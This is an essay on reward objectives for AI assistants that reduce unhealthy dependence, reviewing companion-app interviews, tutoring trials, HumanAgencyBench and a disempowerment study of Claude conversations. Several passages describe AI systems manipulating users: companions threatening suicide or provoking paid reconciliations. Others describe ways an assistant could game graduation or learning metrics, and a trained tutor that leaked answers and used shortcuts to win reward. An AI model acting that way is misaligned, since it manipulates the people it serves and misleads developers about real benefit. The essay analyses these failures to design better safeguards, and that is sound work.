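Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had dated AI companions, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. One woman decided to delete the app after her exam because she no longer needed its support, a clear case of graduation, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. When another woman tried to break up with her companion over his possessiveness, he threatened to kill himself. A third said her companion started arguments that used up her free daily messages,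 and then she had to pay to make up with him.

Chen and Hiniker attribute this to designs that serve the companies' profits. That is plausible, but they saw only what users reported and chose to share, and another user had based the character who threatened suicide on a mentally ill character from a book. A sample of sixteen people, some recruited because they had posted about their relationships, also can't show how common any of this is. Their first recommendation, that companions should let people leave, holds regardless.

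Developers could easily check this by having a grader find users' goodbyes and mark any reply that tries to delay the user. In three sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, between 11.5% and 23.2% included an explicit goodbye, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. Because the rule applies to single replies, checking it doesn't require a follow-up. It would be a sensible minimum for any assistant, whether or not the developer also rewards graduation.

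### Chatbots with a planned end

Few chatbots have planned endings. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, report that no major companion platform has built one. They collected posts from five Reddit communities about losing a companion and read about 800 closely. People who had ended the relationship themselves tended to write about it as finished, while those whose companion had changed after a company's update often kept trying to bring the old one back. One person left a companion that had helped them realize they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out. The comparison is suggestive, but people who chose to leave may already have been readier for the relationship to end.

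The researchers made their prototype companion a cloud because clouds form and disperse. When the user does something difficult, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to consider ending the connection. The cloud tells them they will keep what they practised, and a final screen lists the conversations they started and the friendships they kept up. The researchers offer these screens as illustrations for designers to discuss, so nobody knows yet whether users would find such an ending helpful or feel dismissed.

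Therapy programs provide better evidence, though little of it is about how help ends. The Valley News reports that Therabot is still not available to the public. In its published 2025 trial, participants had a four-week course with the chatbot, and the researchers measured symptoms again at eight weeks. This is close to the follow-up a graduation reward needs, but unless people have stopped using the chatbot by then, it can't show that gains last without it. GAIA's deprexis is a structured course with an end, more like a workbook than an open conversation. According to Meyer and colleagues, people in its trials improved even when they stopped before finishing the course, and early gains were associated with benefits that lasted up to three years. GAIA ran these trials on its own product, and no comparable result exists for an open-ended chatbot.

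Meanwhile, help from mental health apps can end without any plan for the user. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports that two apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from the app stores while its researchers were testing them. The apps had more than three million users, who got no notice or help with moving elsewhere.

### How an assistant could graduate people who still need help

An assistant that helps write the goals can make them easier to reach. Suppose it persuades Ana to expect less, so that one arranged evening a month and four or five bad nights a week become the expected level. She would then score 50 before anything had changed, and the same outcome at follow-up would score 62.4 instead of 50. Rewarding the change in T from her starting point removes this advantage, since the gain is 12.4 either way. But the assistant could still suggest smaller steps between levels,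 or goals that Ana was about to reach anyway. She should therefore write her goals in a separate form before she has talked to the assistant much, and someone other than the assistant should check that the levels are far enough apart to matter.

Declaring success early is just as easy, because worry comes and goes. Suppose Ana lies awake five nights in the first week, then four, five, one and four in the following weeks. An assistant that chooses when to assess her progress will congratulate her at the end of the fourth week. The developer can prevent this by fixing the follow-up date when she sets the goal, say five months ahead, and asking the questions in a separate survey.

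A subtler method is to get rid of difficult users. The assistant could become brisk with someone who isn't improving, or decide that the problem is beyond it. Human therapists face the same temptation. The CRPO, which regulates psychotherapists in Ontario, forbids them to end therapy because they dislike a client. They must also make reasonable efforts to explain the decision and refer the client elsewhere where appropriate. Referral is often right, but leaving out clients who move elsewhere can make a service's average results look better than they are. In the OQ-45 data, 11.3% of clients went to another service during treatment, and they had hardly improved (effect size 0.02).

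Users who leave in frustration distort the count in a similar way. Suppose 100 people set a goal. Forty meet it and keep it up, 35 are still working on it, and 25 give up on the assistant in frustration. A company that treats everyone who stopped as a graduate would report 65%. If it counted only people with a planned ending, as Stiles and colleagues did, it would report 100%. The correct rate is 40%, calculated from everyone who set a goal, with people who don't answer the follow-up counted as not having met it. Because difficult users stay in the total, a company can't raise this rate by discharging them.

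If training counted every return as a failure, it would favour an assistant that made people feel foolish for coming back, including some who were relapsing. Meyer and colleagues point out that many people use digital treatments in episodes, when something goes wrong, and that this may be the right dose for them. Training should not penalise the assistant for a booster conversation if the user still meets the goal at follow-up.

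### Ana's last check-in and Ben's next conversation

The objective works well for Ana, provided she wants it. She tells the assistant she would like to sleep better and see more people, and they agree to keep her worries to half an hour each evening. After a month they move to twice a week, then once a week. Near the end they write a plan that if she lies awake three nights in a row, she will call her sister before opening the app, and can come back to the assistant if that doesn't help. Five months after setting the goals, she gets a survey about her evenings and nights.

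The reward covers only the goals Ana set. If she spends the freed half-hours chatting with the assistant about films, she still graduates, and her six hours a week with it may not fall. If she had set no goals, the objective would do nothing for her. Nobody knows how many people would set goals with a general assistant, and users would soon tire of an assistant that kept asking them to.

Ben values having someone to talk to and isn't working towards an ending. He would lose what he values without the assistant, because the assistant is the one he talks to. G is therefore zero for him whatever the assistant does. That does him no harm in itself, but if the developer averages graduations over all users, the assistant has a reason to talk Ben into a goal he doesn't care about, or to treat him as someone who lowers the average. The developer should therefore count only people who chose a goal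 themselves. Ben might choose one some day, such as filling in his benefits forms without help. Once he can do that, the topic ends, and he and the assistant can talk about something else the next evening.

A therapist applying Standard 10.10 would have no reason to end Ben's conversations, since he still needs them, benefits from them, and is content with them on reflection. The rule against abandonment applies to him more directly. Before withdrawing the assistant or changing it heavily, the company should give him several months' notice and practical help finding other companionship, such as a telephone befriending service, while he can still talk it over with the assistant.

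## Fading help as the user becomes able

A graduation reward gives the assistant credit once the user manages alone, but no guidance on how to get her there. Teachers traditionally use fading, which means helping a lot at first and withdrawing the help as the learner improves. Fading works best for skills that a teacher can test, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics.

### From scaffolding to missing steps

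*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term scaffolding for the way an adult helps a child with a task too hard for the child alone. In the study, a tutor helped young children build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The adult takes charge of the parts the child can't yet manage, so that the child can concentrate on the rest. Wood later turned this into a rule of giving more help after a failure and less after a success.

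In the late 1980s, Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed teaching reading, writing and mathematics the way a tailor trains an apprentice. In this method, which they called cognitive apprenticeship, the teacher does the task while thinking aloud, coaches the learner through it, and then gradually gives less help.

Alexander Renkl and Robert Atkinson made the stepping back precise, using worked examples. A worked example of (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 shows every step:

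1. Rewrite 1/2 as 4/8.
2. Subtract: 7/8 − 4/8 = 3/8.
3. Multiply: 3/8 × 5/6 = 15/48.
4. Simplify: 15/48 = 5/16.

The learner first studies a complete example. The next example leaves out step 4, the one after that leaves out steps 3 and 4, and eventually only the problem is left. Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues (2011) report in *Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving* that learners did better with this procedure than when they alternated between complete examples and unaided problems.

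Worked examples should be phased out as the user learns because they stop helping. A beginner who doesn't know where to start learns more from a worked example than from trying to solve the problem unaided. But someone who can already subtract fractions has to read through steps she could do faster herself, and the examples can slow her progress. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

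In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on computer tutors, described the assistance dilemma, in which too much help deprives learners of practice and too little leaves them stuck. They considered it unsolved because no theory specified how much help a given learner needs at a given moment. General assistants mostly provide too much help, since they will do the whole task for anyone who asks.

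### A tutor that adjusts its help

Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues, in *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, set out to combine worked examples with the Cognitive Tutor, a program that gives students problems, feedback and hints. The program keeps a running estimate of the probability that a student has learned each skill. An adaptive tutor can use this estimate, p, to decide how much help to give. It repeats three steps:

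1. Choose the help. If p is below 0.5, show a complete example and ask the learner to name the rule behind each step. If p is between 0.5 and 0.95, leave out the last steps. If p is 0.95 or more, give no help.
2. Update p after the answer.
3. Go back to step 1 with the new p.

The thresholds are a design choice. The usual update formula, known as Bayesian knowledge tracing, is

after a right answer: p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

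after a wrong answer: p′ = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

then, either way: p(next) = p′ + (1 − p′)t

Here s is the chance that someone who has the skill slips, g is the chance that someone who doesn't have it guesses correctly, and t is the chance of learning the skill from the problem just attempted.

Suppose Maya starts at p = 0.30, with s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.1. After a right answer, p′ is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, and the last formula raises it to 0.69.

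| Problem | Help | Answer | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete example | right | 0.69 |
| 2 | Last steps missing | wrong | 0.30 |
| 3 | Complete example | right | 0.69 |
| 4 | Last steps missing | right | 0.92 |
| 5 | Last steps missing | right | 0.98 |
| 6 | None | wrong | 0.89 |
| 7 | Last steps missing | right | 0.98 |
| 8 | None | | |

After Maya's mistake on problem 2, the program shows the complete example again, because she has given little evidence that she can do without it. After her mistake on problem 6, it restores only part of the help, since that mistake may well have been a slip. A fixed schedule that removed all help from problem 6 onwards would have given her no help after that mistake.

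To compare fixed and adaptive fading, Otieno and colleagues randomly assigned 57 German students aged about 16 to three versions of a geometry tutor, with 19 in each group. One version faded worked examples on a fixed schedule, another faded them according to how well the student explained the steps, and the third gave no examples. The adaptive group did best and the group without examples did worst. The adaptive group scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than the other two groups combined straight after the lesson, and 0.59 higher a week later.

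Adaptive fading's lead over the combined groups is weaker evidence that it works better than fixed fading than it seems, because one of those groups had no examples. With so few students, the immediate difference is also statistically significant at the usual threshold only if one assumes beforehand that adaptive fading can't do worse. A classroom experiment largely reproduced the results, and it is encouraging that the advantage lasted a week.

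Otieno and colleagues then looked at which mistakes during the lesson best predicted students' test scores. Students who often named the wrong geometric rule did worse on later tests (correlations between −0.41 and −0.65). Wrong numerical answers were much weaker predictors (−0.12 to −0.34). A tutor that fades help should therefore check learners' explanations as well as their answers. These checks matter even more for a chatbot that can supply the right answer itself.

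### GPT-4 in Turkish classrooms

The best-known experiment on what happens when students lose access to a chatbot took place in a large high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students, giving some a tutor based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and the rest no AI. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, covering around 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

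During practice, one group of classes had only their books and notes. The second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT's, whose prompt contained the current problem and directions to act as a tutor. The third had GPT Tutor, whose prompt also contained the correct solution, the mistakes teachers expected, and directions to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Group | Practice score (out of 1) | Exam score (out of 1) |
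|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Compared with the group without AI, students using GPT Base scored an estimated 48% higher in practice, and those using GPT Tutor scored an estimated 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as that group.

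Students with GPT Base did not think they had done worse or learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done. A reward based on their ratings would not have reflected the harm from GPT Base and would have overstated the benefit of GPT Tutor.

GPT Base also made many mistakes. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But these mistakes don't seem to explain the lower exam scores. On problems where GPT Base tended to reason wrongly, students did much worse in practice but hardly any worse on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues think students scored lower mainly because they used GPT Base as a crutch and did not engage with the material.

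The experiment supports limiting help, but GPT Tutor had the correct solutions as well as an instruction to withhold them, and either could have made the difference. Students who used it scored much higher in practice but learned no more than students who used their books. GPT Tutor also did not fade its help. It gave hints and withheld answers for strong and weak students alike, so the experiment did not test whether withdrawing the hints over time would have produced a gain.

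### Giving up sooner

People who get used to immediate answers may also stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 US adults recruited online. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given the solution to each problem, so they could get it by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

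| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could meet that requirement by copying its answers. The second used a pretest without AI instead. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading experiment found significant differences in both measures, so the evidence for lower unaided scores is stronger than the evidence for giving up.

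In the second experiment, participants also reported how they had used GPT-5. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may simply have been more persistent. Still, the pattern resembles the Turkish result, in which hints avoided the harm but did not improve on practice alone.

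Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Seeing a problem solved in seconds may change people's sense of how long it should take, so working alone feels like more effort. People who don't struggle with a problem also don't find out that they could have solved it. The researchers tested participants right after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day, but they cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework later performed worse.

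They doubt that a Socratic chatbot, which asks questions instead of giving answers, would do more than help at the margins, because people would still be tempted to hand over the work. The Turkish results look more promising, but staff in those classrooms made sure students used no other programs. At home, a student who is tired of hints can paste the problem into another chatbot. A guarded tutor can prevent harm among people who keep using it, but this doesn't show that it prevents harm in general.

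Both experiments removed the AI all at once. A trial of fading would add a group whose help decreased as their unaided answers improved, and compare them with groups that had constant hints or no AI. Everyone would take the same unaided test a few weeks later. The geometry experiment is the closest of the three to this design, but its tutor used a fixed set of problems and rules rather than open conversation.

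### Training a model to teach

GPT Tutor depended on instructions that teachers helped write for every problem. Reinforcement learning can instead train the model itself to hold back. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. The student was another language model, and training rewarded whole conversations, eight for each of 10,000 problems. Rewritten slightly, the reward for a conversation is

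reward = share of later attempts that are right − λ · v

The first term comes from the student model's repeated attempts at the problem after the conversation. Other language models judge whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its help was constructive, and v is 1 if any judgement goes against the tutor and 0 otherwise. As with dependence, λ sets the size of the penalty for a violation.

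Suppose the tutor tells the student the answer in one conversation and gives only hints in another. The student then gets 75% of its attempts right in the first and 50% in the second. At λ = 0, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.50, so training reinforces giving the answer. At λ = 0.75, the rewards are 0 and 0.50, so training reinforces hinting.

The table shows how the trained models and three comparison models did on 500 new problems. The second column is the rise, in percentage points, in the share of problems the student solved after the conversation.

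| Tutor | Rise in solved problems | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Same model before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Rewarding the student's success alone produced a tutor that gave the answer away nine times out of ten. With small penalties, tutors often found shortcuts, such as asking "2+3=?" when the answer was 5. A moderate penalty made the tutor give away far fewer answers and still left the student much better off than the untrained tutor did. But the tutor at λ = 1 gave away more answers than the one at λ = 0.75, so developers can't assume that a slightly larger penalty will improve the tutor's behaviour. In a stricter version, which worked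 more like a constraint, any objection from a judge cancelled the credit for the student's success. The model kept nearly all of its own mathematical ability, with its score on a standard set of school problems falling from 86.8% to 86.1%.

The student's "later" success was measured immediately after the conversation, on the same problem, with the whole conversation still in its input. That is like testing Maya with the tutor's notes on her desk. It explains why giving away the answer earns such a high reward when λ is 0. The penalty discourages giving away the answer but doesn't test whether the student has learned anything. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that learning requires a delayed test on related problems, and that they haven't tried their tutors on real students. Unlike the simulated student, real students may get bored with hints or look up the answer elsewhere.

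### Testing people later, without help

All of this points to the same measure. The assistant should be judged by what people can do some time later on their own:

L = unaided score weeks later, with this assistant − unaided score weeks later, with the baseline

The Turkish experiment gave its exam on the same day instead of weeks later. Compared with books and notes, L was −0.054 for GPT Base and about zero for GPT Tutor. L is much easier to check than the measures for friendship or comfort, because anyone can mark a fractions test. As with referrals, a developer can estimate L only for groups, but doesn't need information about anyone's relationships.

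An assistant could game L by withholding help. If Maya asks why 1/2 becomes 4/8 and the assistant tells her to think harder, she may work it out and do well on the test, or she may give up. As with graduation, the score has to cover everyone who started, including those who gave up. Bastani and colleagues handled a related problem well by still counting students in their original groups when laptops arrived late and five sessions went ahead without the assigned tutor.

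An easy test also raises the score, particularly if the assistant writes it or knows what will be on it. The assistant could drill Maya on fractions with denominators of 8 and leave her unable to work with thirds. Someone else should write the test, include unfamiliar problems, and keep it out of the training data. The geometry experiment did some of this by including problems that applied the same principles in a different setting, such as a sailor navigating by the stars.

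Many tutoring programs offer a series of hints that ends with the answer, and students often game them by clicking through to the last one. If the program counts the copied answer like any other, it will overestimate their skill and withdraw help too early. The program can avoid this by treating a right answer after a hint as weaker evidence of skill. If Maya had used hints on problem 4 and the program had set the chance of a lucky guess at 0.6 instead of 0.2, her p would have risen to 0.79 instead of 0.92.

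Restoring help after errors creates the opposite temptation, since a student who wants the complete example can get it by typing a wrong answer. Asking for an explanation also helps here because an explanation is harder to fake, though not much harder for a student with a second chatbot open.

### Jobs, advice and comfort

Most people who ask an assistant for something want the thing itself. Someone writing to a landlord to recover a deposit would find a lesson on formal letters a nuisance. Fading suits people who want to learn or who need a skill for later, but they may make the same request as people who only want the result. A student may also want the finished essay more than the skill. FutureEd's *From the Field* relays an Anthropic report that many college students appear to use AI to obtain answers. An assistant can ask once what the person wants and accept the reply, while a school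 can set stricter rules for its own tutor. Either is better than training a general assistant to hold back help from everybody.

An assistant can fade its help with personal advice, but it can't easily tell when to restore that help. Suppose a man used to know what to say after a quarrel with his partner, but now asks the assistant every time. The assistant could write the first message for him, then suggest only what the next should cover, then comment on his own draft, and finally leave him to write alone. Nobody can mark his messages right or wrong, though, because his partner may be angry after a good apology and pleased by a dishonest one. A program that restored help after every quarrel would therefore often do so when his message wasn't the problem. He is a better judge of whether he can manage, if he is asked when he isn't in the middle of a quarrel.

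Fading help suits some parts of coping but not comfort. Noticing that a worry is going round in circles and getting back to sleep are skills, and a person can practise them with less and less prompting, much as therapists space out their last sessions. Being listened to and having friends aren't skills, so people don't need them less with practice. A friend who grew cooler each time someone coped well would hurt them, and might teach them to hide it when things were going well.

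The rule for restoring help is worse still, because an assistant that becomes warmer when Ana has a bad night and more distant when she sleeps rewards her for being distressed. Without meaning to, she may start describing her nights as slightly worse than they were, because the conversation is better when she does. The assistant should fade its instructions on how to fall asleep but keep its warmth the same.

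### Ana's messages and Ben's forms

Ana checks every message to her new manager with the assistant before sending it. If she says she would like to stop needing this, the assistant can use how much it changes in her drafts as a rough estimate of her ability. When it has found nothing important to correct in nine of her last ten drafts, it can tell her so and suggest she send the next one without checking. If a message goes badly, she can bring it back and they can look at what happened.

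An assistant rewarded for continued use could learn to keep correcting Ana's drafts, since there is always a comma to move or a sentence to soften. Each suggestion would make her feel that she still isn't ready to write alone. A developer could check for this by having people compare her drafts with the corrected versions without knowing which is which. If they see no difference, the corrections were unnecessary. Some weeks later, the developer could also use a short survey to ask Ana how many messages she now sends on her own and whether she worries about them.

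If Ben wants to fill in his benefits forms himself, the assistant could explain every question this year and only the ones he asks about next year. He fills them in so rarely that he will probably have forgotten some of it by then, and the assistant should help more again if he needs it, without suggesting that he has failed. On a day when he is in pain, he may just want the form done, and the assistant should do it. The assistant should not talk to him less just because he can fill in a form or get through a bad evening alone.

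## Supporting the user's autonomy

Gradually reducing help with benefits forms suits Ben only if he wants to fill them in himself. The other objectives also suit him only if he wants to use the assistant less, spend more time with people or have a planned ending. An objective based on autonomy leaves that judgement to the user. It rewards the assistant for helping people act from their own reasons, even when those reasons lead them to rely on it. In the notation used so far, training maximizes R + νA, where A measures support for autonomy and ν sets how much usefulness to trade for it, though a good A is hard to find.

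### Acting from one's own reasons

The idea of supporting autonomy comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s. They argue that people do well when they can meet three needs. Autonomy is the sense of acting for reasons one accepts as one's own. Competence is the sense that one can do what one sets out to do. Relatedness is the sense of caring about other people and mattering to them.

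Autonomy in this sense differs from independence, which means managing without others. A woman who asks her doctor to choose between two treatments because she trusts him and doesn't want to spend a week reading studies is relying on him autonomously. A man who refuses a walking stick because his father would have been ashamed of him is independent but not autonomous, since he is giving in to pressure. In a 2005 study, Ryan and colleagues found that people who were more willing to turn to others in emotional moments tended to have greater well-being, and that people turned most readily to those who supported their autonomy.

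Researchers in this tradition often measure autonomy by asking people why they do something. People rate several kinds of reason, and a common summary, the relative autonomy index, weights them like this:

index = 2 × enjoyment + personal importance − guilt − 2 × outside pressure

Suppose Ana has started ringing her sister every Sunday after the assistant suggested it, and she rates her reasons from 1 to 7.

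| Ana's reasons for ringing | Enjoyment | Importance | Guilt | Pressure from the assistant | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| She wants the assistant to stop asking | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | −9 |

The weights are a convention, and researchers disagree about whether reasons lie on a single scale, but the index measures guilt, which a reward for offline contact misses. Ben could answer the same questions about his daily conversations with the assistant. If he rates enjoyment and importance at 6 and the other two at 1, he scores 15, even though the assistant provides all his support and he will never graduate from it.

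Supporting autonomy does not by itself prevent the assistant from displacing other relationships. Ana might freely choose to spend six hours a week with the assistant while her friendships lapse. Deci and Ryan would call that a loss of relatedness, and nobody has settled how far a chatbot can meet that need. A developer who adopts this objective would therefore still need the cap on how much users' contact with other people can fall.

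### Measuring support for autonomy

People support someone's autonomy when they offer real choices, give reasons for their suggestions, ask how the other person sees the matter, and avoid pressure such as guilt or "you must". Suppose Ana wants to complain to her manager about her hours. An assistant could tell her to send a firm message tonight or everyone will walk over her. It would help her more by asking what she hopes will change, drafting one message that requests a meeting and another that states the complaint, and explaining the possible drawbacks of each.

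In medicine, the usual measure of autonomy support is the Health Care Climate Questionnaire. Patients rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that their clinician gave them choices, understood how they saw things and showed confidence in their ability to change. The score is the average of their answers, so it measures how supported they felt.

The evidence that this kind of support improves health is fairly good. Geoffrey Williams and colleagues randomly assigned 1,006 smokers to an intensive program designed around the theory or to ordinary care in the community. People in the program felt more supported, had more reasons of their own for quitting, and were more likely to stop. They also used more medication, so it is hard to say how much the style of the conversations contributed. In 2021 Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues pooled 73 studies of health programs based on the theory and found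 small to medium improvements in behaviour, some of which lasted after the programs ended. Most such programs combine several kinds of help, so the same doubt applies.

In 2018, Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Ryan proposed a model for technology called METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience). Researchers using it measure the three needs separately at several levels, including the decision to adopt a product, its interface, the tasks people do with it and their lives as a whole. A survey about a chatbot's interface alone would miss a user's feeling that she has lost control of her time. Ana may feel fully in control of the chat window, where she can change the subject, edit a draft or stop at any time, and still feel that she spends more of her evenings there than she wants to.

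Trials of chatbots offer much less evidence about supporting autonomy. Anderson and colleagues cite one in which people readily took a chatbot's personal advice but felt no better for it, and another in which flattering models made people more dependent and less inclined to act considerately towards others. These results show that following advice and liking it are poor signs of benefit, but they don't show what an autonomy-supportive chatbot would do. To find out, a developer would have to randomly assign people to a directive or a supportive version of the same assistant, then ask them months later about their reasons, their relationships and any decisions they regret.

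### Six behaviours in HumanAgencyBench

Graders can also score an assistant's replies directly. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willingly through action, and tests 25 models on six behaviours meant to support it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts and helped select 500 for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, then scored each reply by deducting points from 10 for faults on a written list.

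| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of, say, money | Helping on the user's terms | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph | Correcting it unprompted | 39.6% |
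| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Guiding questions and background | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the model's limits | 33.0% |

No developer scored well on every measure. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. In those prompts, a user might care a great deal about palindromes, and the models tended to steer the user towards money instead. On deferring important decisions, Anthropic averaged 59.5%, OpenAI 26.1% and xAI 17.8%. The newest models tested date from the summer of 2025, and developers have since replaced that generation.

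The scores also depend on a particular view of what supports a person's agency. People evidently disagree about this, and a precise grader can't remove that disagreement. In a check with 468 people, o3 agreed moderately with the average human rating (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but individual raters agreed much less with the average of the others (0.32).

On Sturgeon and colleagues' Maintain Social Boundaries test, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%. This is a large decline under the test's rubric, but it is harder to judge under self-determination theory, because an adult who asks for a companion and knows what a chatbot is may be acting entirely for their own reasons. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would consider such a relationship appropriate. They also warn developers not to train models to raise these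 scores, and they say that multi-turn conversations need study, since every prompt in the benchmark is a single message.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Real conversations give a better idea of how often chatbots undermine autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Under this definition, losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars when one has GPS, is not in itself disempowering, and neither is deferring to someone.

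A small Claude model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from none to severe on three risks: that the chatbot distorted the user's picture of reality, made moral judgements for the user, or took over actions that express the user's values. The ratings mostly measured potential harm, because transcripts rarely show what a person's values are. The model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

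Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential for distorting reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for people like Ana.

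In one pattern, users asked what to say to a romantic interest over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and received complete messages, including emojis and how many hours to wait before sending each one. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of harmful actions like these in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Both are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message may never return to say so.

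Among users whose conversations showed moderate or severe reliance, most had other support with gaps in it, much like Ana. About a quarter had no working support, either because support was absent or because they had rejected it.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Approval fell well below average only in conversations with signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, and these often included expressions of regret. The ratings cover whole conversations and don't show how the same users would have rated different replies. Still, a reward based on approval would probably reinforce the chatbot's part in a delusion,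 because the user does not recognize the delusion.

A standard reward model did little to reduce disempowering replies either. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Picking from more replies left the share of disempowering ones roughly unchanged, so developers who want to reduce them will have to reward something else.

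### Rewarding a person's influence on the future

One candidate is a mathematical quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions affect what happens later. It uses mutual information:

I(a; s⁺) = average of log₂ [ P(s⁺ | a) / P(s⁺) ]

Here a is the person's action now and s⁺ is a later state of the world. P(s⁺ | a) is the chance of that state after that action, and P(s⁺) is its chance overall. The result, in bits, is how much better someone could predict the later state by knowing the action.

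Suppose Ana can apply for pottery or choir on Thursdays and is equally likely to pick either. If both have places, her application determines which class she attends, and the formula gives log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. If both are full, she stays at home whichever she applies for, and the formula gives 0. An assistant that found two classes with places would raise the value from 0 to 1 bit. An assistant that then signed her up for pottery without asking would bring it back to 0, even if pottery was the better choice.

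Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the largest value this quantity could reach, over all the ways a person might act. That is hard to compute. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace it with effective empowerment, which uses the way the person really acts:

effective empowerment = average of Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

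The sum runs over time steps t, sₜ is the situation at step t, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The method's main attraction is that an assistant can raise this number without working out what the person wants.

The assistant was tested in simulation, not with real people. In a grid where a simulated person had to reach a goal past movable blocks, it clearly beat an earlier empowerment method once there were five or more blocks. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, it helped a simulated player trained to imitate human play. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91, compared with 39 when the assistant tried to infer the player's goals and 69 when it moved at random.

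A proof also shows that, over long horizons, more empowerment guarantees a higher floor on how well people achieve their goals. It assumes that those goals are spread evenly over every possible outcome, which is not true of anyone. Myers and colleagues themselves give the counterexample of a family that has far fewer choices of holiday after having a child, and nobody wants an assistant that discourages having children for that reason.

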